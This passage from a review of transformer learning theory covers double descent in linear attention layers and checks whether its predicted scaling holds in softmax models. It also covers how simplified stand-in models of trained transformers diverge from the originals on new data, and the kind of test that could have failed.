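Similar stages also appear in *Focus and Dilution* (2026), which analyses attention training from small weights. In the first stage, other weights align along a single direction while the query and key matrices stay close to zero. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* uses a merged query-key matrix, although it acknowledges that the choice between merged and separate matrices can lead to "markedly different learning trajectories".

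### Learning curves from linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how much training data a linear attention layer needs to learn regression from a prompt. They trained the layer on a fixed set of $n$ prompts with $d$-dimensional inputs. It has about $d^2$ weights that matter, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $d^2$. The number of examples per prompt and the number of different training tasks only have to grow in proportion to $d$.

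The theory predicts double descent, where the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the training set grows. With many tasks and long prompts, and $\tau = n/d^2$, the error for noise variance $\rho$ is

$$1-\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\tau}\ \ (\tau<1), \qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}\ \ (\tau>1).$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the error is 0.52 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.20 at $\tau = 0.9$, 1.01 at $\tau = 0.99$ and 0.03 at $\tau = 1.5$. Close to $\tau = 1$, the layer has barely enough weights to fit every training prompt, including the noise, and the weights that do so work badly on new prompts.

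Lu and colleagues didn't expect the linear layer's algorithm to carry over to full transformers, but they tested the predicted scaling, double descent, and switch from memorising the training tasks to learning new ones. They trained models with softmax attention alone and models with up to three blocks of softmax attention and MLPs, and all of them showed double descent. When they fitted the position of the peak as $n \propto d^a$, the exponent $a$ was 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 with two blocks, 2.08 with three, and 1.87 for linear attention with separate matrices.

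These exponents are fairly close to 2, when they could have been near 1 or 3. But the number of weights in all these models also grows like $d^2$, because their attention matrices and MLP layers have sides of length $d+1$. Anyone who expected the peak where the data barely outnumber the weights would have predicted the same exponent without a theory of attention. An MLP whose width grew like $d^2$ would have separated the two explanations better, because the number of weights would grow like $d^3$.

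The two-block model also switched from memorising to learning, but earlier than the theory predicts. In the theory, the switch happens when the number of training tasks equals $d$. The two-block model's gap between error on new tasks and error on training tasks approached zero with fewer than $d$ tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the more powerful model may need fewer tasks to generalise.

They also doubt that double descent would survive the way companies train large language models, even though it carried over to a different architecture. Such language models mostly see fresh text at each step, while the models in the experiment went through the same prompts thousands of times.

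### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers can simplify a trained model instead of training a separate linear transformer. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests how reliable this is, using two-layer transformers trained to match 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After training, the paper simplifies the second layer's keys and queries by keeping only the directions with the most variance, or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

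On bracket patterns from the training data, a simplified model that kept only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The leading directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones that the original needed for harder cases.

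*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a small MLP. Simplified to two principal components, the network still recognised an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the softmax with attention to the highest-scoring token alone. The simplified model agreed well with the original except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where it was slightly more accurate because the original mistakenly spread some of its attention over other tokens.

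Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that appeared to be an induction head. When the models had to repeat an earlier word, simplifying this one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unfamiliar languages. So even when a mechanism carries over to larger models, a simplified version of the head can misrepresent how well the original works on new text. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java, possibly because other clues in human-written code help to predict the brackets.

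### Tests that could have failed

For the best-supported findings, researchers first derived a specific prediction from the small model, then changed something in a fuller one and compared the result with a case where the prediction would fail. For example, mixing the keys should let one layer do induction, and ordinary one-layer models provide the comparison. Zhang and colleagues could similarly compare softmax models with merged and separate matrices.

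The evidence linking prompting to gradient descent weakened when researchers reordered the examples or used untrained networks as a control. Ahn and colleagues' comparison has no such control. Other researchers had found that several of the five features are weaker or absent in image networks, so they aren't universal. But Zhang and colleagues prove that, on regression prompts, a linear attention layer with merged matrices is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the prompt's entries. An ordinary deep linear network trained on heavy-tailed data might therefore show the same five features, in which case they would be little evidence about attention.
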